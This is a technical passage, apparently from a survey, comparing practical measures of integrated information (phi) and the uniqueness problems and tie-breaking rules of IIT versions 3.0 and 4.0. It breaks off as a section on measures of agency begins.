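A defender could answer that the camera was only an illustration, and that since 2014 the case for integration has rested on the axiom that experience is unified. Such an axiom could outweigh an intuition about grids, but it doesn't by itself imply that the grid is highly conscious. That conclusion also depends on the particular formula that gives the grid a high score, which Tononi and his colleagues had by then changed twice.

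## 2011–2025: Practical versions of phi compared on the same systems

Researchers can calculate phi for a grid of logic gates because every gate follows a known rule. Nobody has such rules for a brain, so researchers who want to test integrated information theory on patients must use recordings, such as voltages from electrodes on the scalp. From 2011, they built versions of phi for such data. Most of these versions are based on the 2008 formula, which compares the information a whole system's present state provides about its past with the information the parts provide separately.

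### Why the 2008 formula fails on recordings

The 2008 formula treats all of a system's previous states as equally likely. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, point out that this makes no sense for voltages, because no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. When the next state depends on several earlier ones, the formula also provides no basis for choosing whether to randomize all of them or only one.

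The formula also requires the probability of every transition from every state. Twenty neurons that each fire or stay silent have about a million joint states. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) note in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* that some states may never occur during a recording.

Barrett and Seth replaced the uniform distribution with the frequencies the system actually shows. If the data are Gaussian, meaning they follow a joint bell curve, the calculation requires only the variances and covariances, which come to 610 numbers for twenty channels and one time step.

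The 2008 formula for phi depends on what a system could do from any starting state, while the replacement depends on what the system actually does. Barrett and Seth preferred the replacement because it fits William James's view of consciousness as a process. But the original theory treats consciousness as a capacity, so a good result on recordings is only indirect evidence for that theory.

### One formula becomes two

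Let X₀ be the system's past state and X₁ its present state, and divide the system into parts A and B. Averaged over all states, the 2008 formula can be written as a loss of information,

φ = I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁),

or as a gain in uncertainty,

φ̃ = H(A₀|A₁) + H(B₀|B₁) − H(X₀|X₁).

Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies shows how the two are related:

φ̃ − φ = H(A₀) + H(B₀) − H(X₀) = I(A₀;B₀).

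The loss of information and the gain in uncertainty differ by the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. If all past states are equally likely, the parts are independent at that moment and the two quantities are equal. In recorded data they usually differ, so they are separate measures. The loss of information is now called whole-minus-sum phi. The gain in uncertainty is called stochastic interaction, which the mathematician Nihat Ay had already introduced for other reasons.

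Whole-minus-sum phi and stochastic interaction give different values for a pair of binary nodes that hold the same random bit and never change it. The present state of the pair gives 1 bit of information about the past, but so does the present state of each node, so whole-minus-sum phi is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction is 0 because the present state of the pair, or of either node, leaves no uncertainty about the past.

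In the other pair, both nodes take the same fresh random bit at every step. The present state contains no information about the past, so whole-minus-sum phi is 0. Each node's past state is uncertain by 1 bit, and so is the pair's, because the nodes always match. Stochastic interaction is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

A single recording of the unchanging bit would show a constant, so every value would be zero. The −1 comes from the probabilities over many copies of the pair. If the shared bit instead flips once in a hundred steps on average, one long recording is enough, and the values are −0.92 and 0.08.

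Neither node affects the other in any of these pairs. Whole-minus-sum phi goes negative because it subtracts the same information twice, once for each node that holds it. Stochastic interaction counts a shared source of noise as integration. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, partly defend the negative values by reading whole-minus-sum phi as a balance between information that only the whole carries and information that the parts duplicate. On this reading, a positive value shows that the whole predicts better than the parts, but a negative value does not show that it predicts worse.

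Barrett and Seth chose whole-minus-sum phi because it directly expresses the idea that a whole exceeds its parts. They reported that the two measures behaved alike on nine test networks, where the values differed by at most 12 percent. The test was weak because every node had its own independent noise, so the parts were never strongly correlated at a single moment.

### Four more measures

Oizumi and colleagues required that integrated information never be negative and never exceed the information that the whole system carries about its past. Whole-minus-sum phi violates the lower limit for the unchanging bit, and stochastic interaction violates the upper limit for the fresh bit. The team also found violations in recordings from the surface of monkeys' brains.

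Their own measure, decoder-based phi, meets both requirements. Someone guessing a system's past state from its present state can extract all the available information by using the true probabilities. Decoder-based phi is the amount of information lost when the guesser instead uses probabilities that treat the parts as independent.

Geometric phi also compares the system with a divided version of itself. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution of past and present and any distribution in which each part's present depends only on that part's own past. The parts can still be correlated at a single moment in the divided version, so shared noise doesn't count as integration. The minimum has no general formula, so researchers have to search for it numerically.

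Calculating causal density does not require dividing the system into parts. For each ordered pair of nodes, it measures how much information the first node's present state adds about the second node's next state when the present states of all the other nodes, including the second, are known. Causal density is the average of these values over all pairs.

Griffith proposed integrated synergy, which is based on partial information decomposition. This method divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only together (synergy). For example, if the target is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads, neither toss alone reveals anything about the target, but together they determine it, so they carry 1 bit of synergy. Integrated synergy is the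 information about a system's next state that its parts cannot supply separately, however the system is divided.

Shannon's theory fixes only three quantities for two sources, but the decomposition has four unknowns, so researchers have to define redundancy separately, and they disagree about how. Suppose the target is a pair of independent coin tosses, and each source records a different one. Each source provides 1 bit. One rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts, which is 1 bit here, even though the sources carry different information. Other rules set it to zero.

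The table gives all six measures, in bits, for four pairs of binary nodes. In the last two pairs, all four joint states are equally likely.

| Pair | Whole-minus-sum phi | Stochastic interaction | Integrated synergy | Decoder-based phi | Geometric phi | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unchanging bit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same fresh bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each keeps its own bit | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
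| Each copies the other | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last four measures in the table give zero for both pairs that distinguish whole-minus-sum phi from stochastic interaction. But these four give different values for nodes that copy each other, which is about the simplest case of mutual influence. Integrated synergy depends on the rule for redundancy, and with the "smaller amount" rule it gives 1 bit for two unconnected nodes.

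### Griffith's gate examples

Griffith used properties that most researchers accept, rather than choosing a rule, to calculate a lower and an upper limit for integrated synergy. He compared these limits with the 2008 phi, averaged over states.

One of Griffith's examples is a pair of nodes in which the first turns on only if both were on, and the second always turns off. Its phi is 0.50 bits. If the second node follows the same rule as the first, it only repeats a calculation the system already makes, but phi drops to 0.19 bits. Griffith thought duplicating a calculation might raise integration or leave it unchanged, but should not lower it. Integrated synergy is provably the same for both systems, between 0.19 and 0.50 bits.

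Griffith also proved that integrated synergy cannot distinguish a pair of nodes that copy each other from a pair that keep their own states. Phi is 2 bits for the copying pair and 0 for the pair that keep their states. Griffith wanted 0 for both, since a copying node combines nothing. By that standard, a ring of copying nodes would also score 0, although the 2008 formula scores it higher than his network of four nodes with different thresholds.

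His limits do not guarantee that result. They are 0 and 1 bit for the ring, and 0.78 and 1.00 bits for the network with different thresholds. The network scores clearly higher under a redundancy rule that gives the lower limit, but the two tie under the "smaller amount" rule, which gives the upper limit.

### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, tried to list the possible measures systematically. He starts from the table of probabilities that takes a system from one state to the next, and approximates it with two separate tables, one for each part. Integrated information is a measure of how bad the approximation is. Defining it takes four choices:

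1. How to construct the separate tables (five options). One can feed a part uniform noise in place of its input from the other part, feed it noise with the observed frequencies, or look for the best-fitting tables.
2. Which probabilities to compare, such as those of the future state, the past state, or both states together (four options).
3. What to assume about the starting state, such as whether it is known (three options).
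4. How to measure the distance between two distributions (seven options).

Together, these give 420 combinations. Tegmark reports that a few basic requirements reduce them to a handful, some of which are identical. But none of the fifteen measures he compares has every property he lists as desirable. Version 3.0, for example, is the only one with a symmetric distance, but he rates it as computationally intractable.

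The classification also shows that the dispute over shared noise is about whether a common cause can integrate a system. In Tegmark's scheme, a system is separable if two independent tables reproduce its transitions exactly. The pair with the unchanging bit is separable, so whole-minus-sum phi's value of −1 is an error. The pair with the fresh bit is not separable, because independent tables would let the nodes differ. By Tegmark's standard, stochastic interaction should therefore be positive for this pair, but Oizumi and colleagues count the same value as a violation.

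### Six measures on the same networks

Mediano and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these measures. Different measures are usually paired with different methods for choosing the weakest division, and the method can matter as much as the formula. Barrett and Seth had found a network with two divisions whose values differed by only about 2 percent after the usual adjustment for capacity. Phi is the unadjusted value, which was 0.18 bits for one division and 0.14 bits for the other. The estimate was near the correct 0.18 in six of ten simulated recordings of 3,000 steps, but in only four with 10,000 steps.

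Mediano and colleagues avoided this by considering only divisions into equal halves and making no adjustment. An eight-node network has 35 such divisions, and they minimized every measure over the same set.

In their simulations, a node's next value is a weighted sum of the present values of the nodes connected to it, plus Gaussian noise. They varied the strength, density and arrangement of the connections, and the correlation c between the noise at different nodes. They expected a good measure to approach zero as c approaches 1, because the nodes then become copies of one another.

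Mediano and colleagues began with two nodes, each of which takes 0.4 times the sum of both nodes' values. The first two columns of numbers in the table are in bits and come from the formulas for this network, with the "smaller amount" rule that the researchers used for redundancy. The last two columns show the effect of raising c in their larger networks.

| Measure | Two nodes, c = 0 | Two nodes, c = 0.9 | Eight nodes, optimized | Random networks |
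|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum phi | 0.12 | −0.65 | No negative values | Falls |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 | Rises | Rises |
| Integrated synergy | 0.28 | 0.02 | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Decoder-based phi | 0.21 | 0.00 | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Geometric phi | 0.30 | 0.30 | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 | Falls slightly | Falls |

For two nodes, only integrated synergy, decoder-based phi and causal density behave as Mediano and colleagues wanted, and all three also rise as the connections get stronger. They no longer agree in larger networks. In a weighted network that Barrett and Seth had optimized for high phi, integrated synergy rises slightly with c. In random networks, integrated synergy falls as c increases, while decoder-based phi rises.

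Mediano and colleagues then compared six eight-node networks without correlated noise, scaled to the same overall coupling strength. The measures fell into three pairs, and the two measures in each pair ranked the networks identically.

| Measures | Networks, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Geometric phi, integrated synergy | One-way ring, weighted optimized, two-way ring, small-world, binary optimized, fully connected |
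| Whole-minus-sum phi, decoder-based phi | One-way ring, weighted optimized, binary optimized, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction, causal density | Weighted optimized, one-way ring, binary optimized, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

A small-world network here is a two-way ring with two long-range shortcuts. The rankings are similar, which Mediano and colleagues found encouraging. But agreement on the two-node test did not predict agreement on this one, because the three measures that respond alike to noise in the two-node network are each in a different pair here.

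The one-way ring's high score is a problem for integrated synergy, because Griffith had wanted rings of copying nodes to score zero. The score also depends on how the networks are made comparable, and the same measure can rank two wiring patterns either way. In 2011 Barrett and Seth gave every connection in their rings a strength of 0.25, and the two-way ring had a whole-minus-sum phi of 0.19 bits, against 0.09 for the one-way ring. If the connections are instead scaled to equal overall coupling, at 0.9 in the one-way ring and 0.45 in the two-way ring, the one-way ring scores higher.

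None of the rankings resembles the one from network theory's small-world index. Mediano and colleagues report a rank correlation of around −0.4 between this index and several of the measures, and conclude that more complex structures integrate less information. But the correlation calculated from their published rankings is −0.2 for geometric phi and integrated synergy, and about zero for decoder-based phi. Six networks are too few to support a conclusion from any of these figures.

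They generated 50 random networks at each combination of connection density and noise correlation. Every measure except geometric phi was highest at an intermediate density. They attribute the decline at high densities to the scaling, which weakens individual connections as their number grows. All the measures except whole-minus-sum phi and stochastic interaction also clearly peaked at intermediate values of the average correlation between nodes.

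Mediano and colleagues treat such a peak as necessary for a measure of complexity, though not sufficient. This requirement resembles the one-hump criterion, and many unrelated formulas can satisfy it. They recommend further work on integrated synergy, decoder-based phi and causal density, but found no two measures that agreed consistently across all the analyses. They also warn against treating any of the six measures as an approximation to the theory's own phi. They studied only linear Gaussian systems and left discrete and non-Gaussian ones for later work.

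### A test against version 3.0

Researchers can test whether the practical measures track the theory's own phi only in tiny systems, because calculating the version 3.0 phi is rarely feasible beyond ten or twelve elements. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, generated 2,032 random networks of three to six binary nodes. Each node turned on if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. They calculated the version 3.0 phi for every reachable state and checked which quantities that are easier to compute predicted it.

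Two shortcuts within the version 3.0 procedure gave values that correlated with the true values at above 0.99. One considers only cuts that separate a single node from the rest of the system, and the other assumes that a cut never creates new concepts. Both still need computing time that grows exponentially with network size, so they extend the procedure to only slightly larger networks.

The measures for recorded data give one value per system, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with the highest phi that each network reached in any state. The table shows the rank correlations.

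| Quantity | Correlation with peak phi, version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Peak phi, 2008 version | 0.84 |
| Number of reachable states | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based phi | 0.82 |
| Lempel–Ziv compression | 0.72 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 |

Decoder-based phi predicts phi well, but so does counting the states that a network can reach, which doesn't measure integration. Much of the success comes from separating two easy groups, networks with a peak phi of exactly 0 and simple loops with a peak of exactly 1. Without them, the correlation for decoder-based phi falls to 0.70. Low scores reliably indicated low phi, but networks with high scores varied widely in phi. Nilsen and colleagues concluded that these measures might help to compare groups of networks, but not individual ones.

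The conditions favoured the practical measures. The simulations started each network from every possible state in turn, which is impossible with a brain. Nilsen and colleagues also cite earlier work on networks with more varied logic gates, where measures of how many different states a system shows correlated less well with version 3.0.

The correlation between the 2008 and 3.0 versions falls to 0.62 for individual states instead of peaks. This figure is more relevant because the theory assigns consciousness to a system in a particular state. The two official versions of phi therefore give only moderately similar results about which states are more conscious.

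### Attempts at unification

Geometric phi comes from a framework that Oizumi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Shun-ichi Amari proposed. The framework uses information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space and the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a kind of distance. It measures how far the real system's distribution is from the nearest distribution that is possible without certain links between past and present.

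Several existing measures fit this pattern and differ only in which links they remove:

- Removing the influence of part A's past on part B's present gives the transfer entropy from A to B, the quantity that causal density averages.
- Removing the influence in both directions gives geometric phi.
- Removing shared noise as well gives stochastic interaction.
- Removing all links between past and present gives the mutual information between them.

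The framework explains some of the disagreements and puts limits on them. Removing more links leaves fewer distributions to choose from, so the distance to the nearest one either stays the same or grows. For any two parts, geometric phi is therefore at least as large as the transfer entropy in either direction, and no larger than stochastic interaction or the mutual information between past and present. The values for the copying pair and the two-node Gaussian network fall within these limits.

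Grouping the measures into one family is real progress, but they still differ, and someone still has to decide which links count. *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* likewise traces the different branches of measures to different ways of defining a split system. The family also excludes whole-minus-sum phi, which can be negative, because a divergence is never negative.

Integrated information decomposition covers whole-minus-sum phi. It extends partial information decomposition from one target to a system with parts in both the past and the present. For two parts, A and B, information at each time can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B, or synergistic. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms, such as information that was unique to A and is now unique to B, or information that both parts held before and still hold.

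Whole-minus-sum phi is the sum of nine of these terms minus a tenth. The nine include transfers between the parts and every term that involves synergy. The tenth is the information that both parts hold at both times. Each part's own mutual information contains this term, so subtracting the mutual information of both parts removes it twice. In the pair with the unchanging bit, this term is 1 bit and all the others are zero, so whole-minus-sum phi is −1. Adding the term back gives a corrected phi of zero for that pair.

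The decomposition shows that whole-minus-sum phi adds together different quantities. A pair that only copies and a pair that only combines inputs can therefore have the same value, so a researcher may learn more from the separate terms than from the total.

Calculating the terms, however, requires sixteen equations. Shannon's theory supplies nine, the mutual informations between A, B or the pair at one time and A, B or the pair at the next. The other seven depend on a definition of redundancy, and Mediano and colleagues reported no consensus on one. Researchers using different definitions can therefore disagree about how much synergy the same recording contains, just as integrated synergy for two unconnected nodes is either 0 or 1 bit depending on the definition.

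## 2017–2026: Whether phi has a unique value, and version 4.0

Researchers who study recordings can calculate several of the practical measures and compare the results. But under integrated information theory, phi itself must have a single value for each system, because the theory identifies phi with the amount of consciousness in that system. Phi would not be unique if the formula gave several values for the same system, or if several formulas fit the theory's axioms equally well. A tie-breaking rule can fix the first problem, but only an argument from the axioms can rule out the rival formulas.

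### Ties in version 3.0

Version 3.0 gives each mechanism one past group of elements as its cause and one future group as its effect. These are supposed to be the groups with the highest φ, but Krohn and Ostwald point out that several groups can tie.

Their example is the network of an OR gate, an AND gate and an XOR gate from the 2014 paper, with only the OR gate on. The OR gate takes its input from the other two, so at least one of them must have been on at the previous step. That leaves three equally likely cases: only the AND gate was on, only the XOR gate was on, or both were. The AND and XOR gates therefore each have a 2/3 probability of having been on, compared with 1/2 if the OR gate's current state is unknown.

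| Possible cause of the OR gate's state | φ | Distance from the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| XOR gate | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both gates | 0.167 | 0.333 |

For a single gate, changing 2/3 to 1/2 moves 1/6 of the probability by one step. The two gates together are twice as far from the uniform distribution. But cutting only one of the two connections again moves just 1/6, and φ is measured using only the least damaging cut.

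The tie affects the network's total because version 3.0 multiplies a concept's φ by its distance from a concept that specifies nothing. The OR gate's concept contributes 0.069 if its cause is one gate and 0.097 if its cause is both gates.

The software for version 3.0 always picks the larger group, because that group specifies information about more elements. Krohn and Ostwald argue for the smaller one, because under the theory's exclusion postulate causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity. The AND gate and the XOR gate are still tied under this rule. They would choose the AND gate, which contributes more to the network's other causes, but they admit that this criterion may not always break ties.

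The OR gate's concept survives the least damaging cut, so this tie does not change Φ. But two of the four concepts that the cut destroys also have ties. The XOR gate is off, which lowers the OR gate's chance of being on next from 3/4 to 1/2 and the AND gate's chance from 1/4 to 0. Each change is 0.25, so the XOR gate's effect could be either gate or both. The OR and AND gates, as one mechanism, also have three tied causes. If we choose the larger group each time, Φ is 1.92. If we choose a smaller group each time, the same cut to the same gates causes a loss of only 1.79. Φ is the loss from the least damaging cut, so it is then at most 1.79.

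In version 3.0, the causes and effects are what the system experiences, so a tie leaves the content of an experience undetermined as well as the amount of consciousness. Moon's *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019) traces this problem to the exclusion postulate. He proposes choosing the cause that makes a difference, according to *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*. Hanson and Walker returned to the difficulty in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023), six years after Krohn and Ostwald's paper.

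Krohn and Ostwald also suggest avoiding the ambiguity by ignoring the distances. Their Φ is the total φ before the cut minus the total φ after it, which is 1.33 for the three gates whichever causes and effects one chooses. They argue that the amount of consciousness should not depend on its content, and mention meditators who report high awareness with little content. But this is a different formula, and one would have to show from the axioms which is right.

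One fault of Krohn and Ostwald's Φ is that it can be negative. The documentation of PyPhi, the software package that calculates phi, warns that cutting a system occasionally creates new concepts. Their Φ is negative if the parts then have a higher total φ than the whole.

Ties can also arise between scales. Version 3.0 assigns consciousness to the scale with the highest phi. Moon and Pae ask what happens if a large part of the brain and a few neurons in the visual cortex tie for the highest phi.

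### Barrett and Mediano's three objections

Barrett and Mediano argue that version 3.0 does not define phi for physical systems in general, even in principle. They set aside ties and the practical difficulty of calculating phi.

Their first objection concerns the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between any two states of a system. For elements that are either on or off, Oizumi and colleagues counted the elements that differ. For elements with more levels, one can add up the differences, take the square root of the sum of their squares, or take only the largest. Suppose that one cut shifts two elements by 3 levels each and another shifts a single element by 5 levels. The first cut has the larger effect if we add the differences (6 against 5), but the smaller effect under the other two rules (4.24 against 5, and 3 against 5). The choice of rule can therefore change which cut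 is the weakest. Barrett and Mediano see nothing in the theory that favours one rule, or that favours the earth mover's distance over other ways of comparing probability distributions.

They also object that phi can be calculated only for a finite set of states. Barrett and Seth had found the same problem when applying the 2008 formula to voltages. One could sort the voltages into bins, but the value would then depend on the bins. The 2008 formula gives two noiseless elements that copy each other a phi of 2 log₂ N bits if each has N levels, which is 2 bits for 2 levels and 16 bits for 256. Under the theory, the correct scale is the one with the highest phi, but no scale has the highest phi in this case because finer bins always increase it. Noise may limit phi in real systems, but Barrett and Mediano want a proof that a limit always exists.

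The remaining objection is that phi requires dynamics without memory, meaning that the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. The example given is a number S that goes up or down by 1 at random at every step, while an observer records only whether S is above a threshold. If S is just above the threshold, it stays above with probability 1/2. If it is any higher, it is certain to stay above at the next step. Calculating phi for this record requires the overall probability of staying above, which depends on how far above the threshold S is likely to be. If S is equally likely to take any of the N values just above the threshold, the probability is 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.95 for N = 10 and 0.9995 for N = 1,000. But S has no upper limit, so no value of N is correct.

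A defender could reply that the observer has chosen a poor description and should record S itself. Barrett and Mediano answer that the theory compares phi across all possible descriptions, so one description without a defined phi leaves the maximum undefined. They add that brain activity has memory at many levels, from electrical recordings at the scalp to currents through single membrane channels.

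The practical measures avoid the last two problems by using the frequencies observed in a system. Barrett and Mediano think the theory itself cannot do this, because a system's statistics could change the moment a recording ends, so the observed frequencies depend on what an observer happens to have seen. They suggest that phi might have to describe a system's structure at one instant, without reference to its past or future, which would make the theory substantially different. They suggest the brain's electromagnetic field as a natural candidate for such a description.

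A more basic question is how much the axioms can settle. Barrett and Mediano, citing a 2018 paper by Bayne on the theory's axiomatic foundations, call it debatable that consciousness depends on whichever scale has the highest phi. One can accept that every experience has definite borders without accepting that a maximum of phi determines them. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the theory's proponents Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) describe the step from axioms to postulates as an "inference to a good explanation" rather than a strict deduction, and they list the soundness and uniqueness of that inference among the open questions.

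### The intrinsic difference

The proponents' main reply is a theorem. Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, consider someone who receives a single symbol and cannot inspect the channel that carried it or the source that sent it. They require a measure of information to have three properties:

- **Causality:** a symbol carries information only if its probability is greater than chance. In the version used for phi, *Mechanism Integrated Information* requires the difference between two distributions to be zero if, and only if, they are identical.
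- **Specificity:** an individual symbol carries the information, so the measure is not an average over symbols.
- **Intrinsicality:** the receiver has to take the symbol as it is and cannot separate signal from noise.

They prove that only one measure has all three. For a distribution P and a comparison distribution Q, the intrinsic difference is

D(P, Q) = max P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)], over all states x.

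The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds the same terms over all states, while the intrinsic difference keeps only the largest. The logarithm measures how far the state's probability rises above chance, which Albantakis and colleagues call informativeness. They call the factor in front of the logarithm selectivity, because it is high only if the probability is concentrated on that state. They measure the product in "intrinsic bits", or ibits.

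For example, a system that fully determines the next state of one on-off unit raises that state's probability from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 1 ibit by the intrinsic difference. With two such units, both measures give 2. If a completely random unit joins the single determined one, the divergence stays at 1 bit. But each of the two possible joint states now has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 by chance, so the intrinsic difference drops to 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits. With ten random units, it would be about 0.001 ibits.

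This penalty can set a system's borders, because adding a determined unit raises the total while adding a noisy one can lower it. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of four units that fully determine their next state and so have 4 ibits of effect information. If one unit reaches its expected state only 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 1.95 ibits, less than the 3 ibits the three reliable units would have without it. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the four units would still have 3.03 bits.

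The new measure can also reverse old rankings. Suppose one system narrows sixteen equally likely states to four, and another narrows two equally likely states to one. The first has more information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (2 bits against 1) but less by the intrinsic difference (0.5 ibits against 1).

### Version 4.0

The journal version of the 4.0 paper appeared in 2023. Its calculation has five steps in two stages, each stage with its own kind of phi. The first three steps identify the conscious system, and the last two measure its consciousness.

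1. For a candidate set of units in its present state, find the past state and the future state with the most intrinsic information. The set specifies these two states and no others.
2. Cut the set into parts by replacing some of the connections between them with noise. Recalculate the intrinsic information for the two chosen states, with the probabilities after the cut taking the place of chance. Take the smaller of the cause and effect values. The weakest cut is the one with the lowest value relative to the number of connections it could sever, and its value before this adjustment is the system integrated information, φ_s.
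3. Compare overlapping sets. The one with the highest φ_s is the complex, and the others do not count.
4. Inside the complex, list the distinctions, which correspond to the concepts of version 3.0. Each is a group of units with its own cause and effect, and these must agree with the states chosen in step 1.
5. List the relations, which are overlaps between causes and effects that specify the same units in the same state. Add the φ of every distinction and every relation. The total is Φ.

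Φ is now the amount of consciousness, while φ_s determines which sets of units are conscious. Albantakis and colleagues show how much the two measures can diverge with three small systems, each of which could run a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. All three have the same inputs and outputs and step through the same cycle of eight states, but their internal connections differ. Two of them have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the other 3.64. The third has a φ_s of zero because some of its connections run in only one direction, and it breaks up into two smaller complexes.

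The separation partly addresses Griffith's complaint that rings of copying nodes score too high. A one-way ring can still be well integrated in version 4.0, but Albantakis and colleagues report that such rings have very few distinctions and relations, so their Φ is low. They still defend their position on grids, which Aaronson used against the theory, arguing that two-dimensional grids of units, like those at the back of the cerebral cortex, explain why space feels extended.

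Version 4.0 no longer needs a distance between states, because the intrinsic difference uses only probabilities. This removes Barrett and Mediano's first objection for anyone who accepts the theorem's premises. The other two remain. Albantakis and colleagues still assume a finite set of states, separate time steps and probabilities that depend only on the present state. They acknowledge that assuming discrete, finite units may be incompatible with current physics.

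### How version 4.0 breaks ties

Albantakis and colleagues give a rule for each kind of tie:

| What is tied | Rule |
|---|---|
| Overlapping sets with the highest φ_s | None of them counts, and the next-best set without a tie does |
| Past or future states of a system | Choose the one with the highest φ_s, then the highest Φ |
| Weakest cuts | Choose the one with the largest loss before the adjustment for size |
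| Causes or effects of a group of units | Choose the one that gives the system the highest Φ |

The last rule usually favours larger groups, so it keeps the preference that Krohn and Ostwald criticized but justifies it differently. Albantakis and colleagues argue that any options still tied in a highly symmetrical system generally lead to structures that are identical from the system's own perspective.

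These rules make phi much better defined, but it is less clear whether they follow from the axioms. For example, in a system of two on-off nodes that copy each other, cutting one of the two connections halves the probability of the expected state, for a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both reduces it to a quarter, for a loss of 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, so they tie. The tie-breaking rule picks the larger loss, so φ_s is 2 ibits. The opposite rule would give 1 ibit.

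Albantakis and colleagues defend their choices with two principles. The principle of maximal existence is that "what exists is what exists the most", and the principle of minimal existence is that nothing exists more than the least it exists. They use the minimal principle to find the weakest cut and the maximal principle to choose between equally weak cuts. Using the minimal principle for both steps would halve the value for the copying pair, and the axioms do not specify which principle to use at each step.

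The rule for overlapping sets has a stranger consequence when two sets tie. Suppose that, among units A, B and C, the pairs AB and BC tie for the highest φ_s, and the set of all three has the next-highest value. The tied pairs exclude each other, so the complex is ABC. If the connection between A and B becomes very slightly stronger, the tie disappears and AB becomes the complex. An exact tie would be rare among noisy neurons, but the theory is supposed to apply to every physical system, including perfectly symmetrical networks of logic gates.

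### What the uniqueness theorem settles

A uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts certain properties must accept a certain formula, but not that the properties are the right ones. A similar result by Bialek and colleagues for predictive information depended on a condition that someone building a forecasting device has good reason to reject.

Causality rules out few alternative measures, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance are also zero only when two distributions are identical. Specificity and intrinsicality rule out most of the alternatives, and neither obviously follows from an axiom about experience. The axiom behind specificity is that every experience is the particular experience it is. One can accept this and still think that the information a brain state carries about its causes is spread over many possible causes. The theory's proponents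 thought so in 2014, when they already had an axiom that experience is specific but compared whole distributions.

The intrinsic difference also violates the 2014 requirement that it should matter whether one element changes or two. The two cuts in the earlier example have earth mover's distances of 0.5 and 1, but the intrinsic difference is 1 ibit for both. Albantakis and colleagues write that the theory's main tenets have stayed the same through all its versions. If so, the same tenets have been used to justify first a requirement and later a measure that violates it, which suggests that they do not determine the formula.

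A proponent could answer that the 2014 requirement was a mistake and that version 4.0 translates the axioms more accurately. Sciences do improve their definitions this way. The three properties also have some appeal apart from the theory, since a receiver who sees one symbol cannot average over symbols that never arrived. On this view the theorem is an advance, because critics can now attack a stated premise instead of an unexplained choice of distance.

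But later work on the theory treats the premises as incomplete. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a revision of the formalism, objects that intrinsic information ignored whether a system provides itself with a range of alternatives, so a perfectly deterministic system could score highly without having any alternatives of its own. The revision renames the old quantity "intrinsic specification" and makes it one of two components of intrinsic information. The other, "intrinsic differentiation", measures how a system defines its own alternatives. Barbosa and colleagues' theorem is still valid, but it singles out only the first of these components.

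Four of the theorem's five authors also wrote the 4.0 paper, and they chose properties that align with the theory's postulates, so the theorem isn't a case of independent convergence either. The evidence would be stronger if researchers who knew nothing of the theory arrived at the same formula from a different starting point, as Church and Turing did for computability.

### What experiments can decide

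Measurements might settle the formula if the axioms cannot, but nobody can calculate φ_s or Φ for a brain. Doing so would require putting the brain into every possible state and observing what follows, then examining every set of units, every cut and every scale. The number of possible relations alone can reach 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 for n units, which is 127 for three units and more than two billion for five. Albantakis and colleagues found a way to add up the relations without listing them, but they say a full analysis is still possible only for idealized systems of a few units.

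They point to studies that used a crude approximation of Φ to tell conscious people from unconscious ones. Like the experiments that Oizumi and colleagues cited for version 3.0, these studies cannot show which formula is correct.

The theory also makes more unusual predictions. Neurons that are silent but able to fire should contribute to an experience, while disabled neurons should not, even if both look the same in a recording. Changing the strength of connections should change an experience even when the neurons' activity stays the same. A clear failure of either prediction would count against the theory as a whole. Confirming them would not show which version of phi is correct, because every official version depends on what a system could do as well as on what it does.

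The prediction that depends most on the formula is about the main complex, the part of the brain with the highest φ_s. Its location should match the region that clinical and experimental evidence identifies as the seat of consciousness, and its units should be at the scale where φ_s is highest. Versions of phi that rank the same networks differently could put its borders in different places. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to calculate φ_s for competing regions of a real brain, or at least bound its value tightly enough to show which region has the highest. Albantakis and colleagues describe the search for such bounds as one of the main areas of current work.

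## 2005–2026: Measures of optimization and agency

Version 4.0 of integrated information theory uses phi to determine where a conscious system begins and ends. Measures of agency usually require someone to draw that border first, and many also require someone to name the goal. An agent, such as a chess program or a mouse looking for cheese, steers outcomes towards a goal. Optimization is broader and includes anything that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Seven well-known attempts to define or measure agency or optimization start from different inputs, which explains much but not all of their disagreement.

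### Control and intelligence

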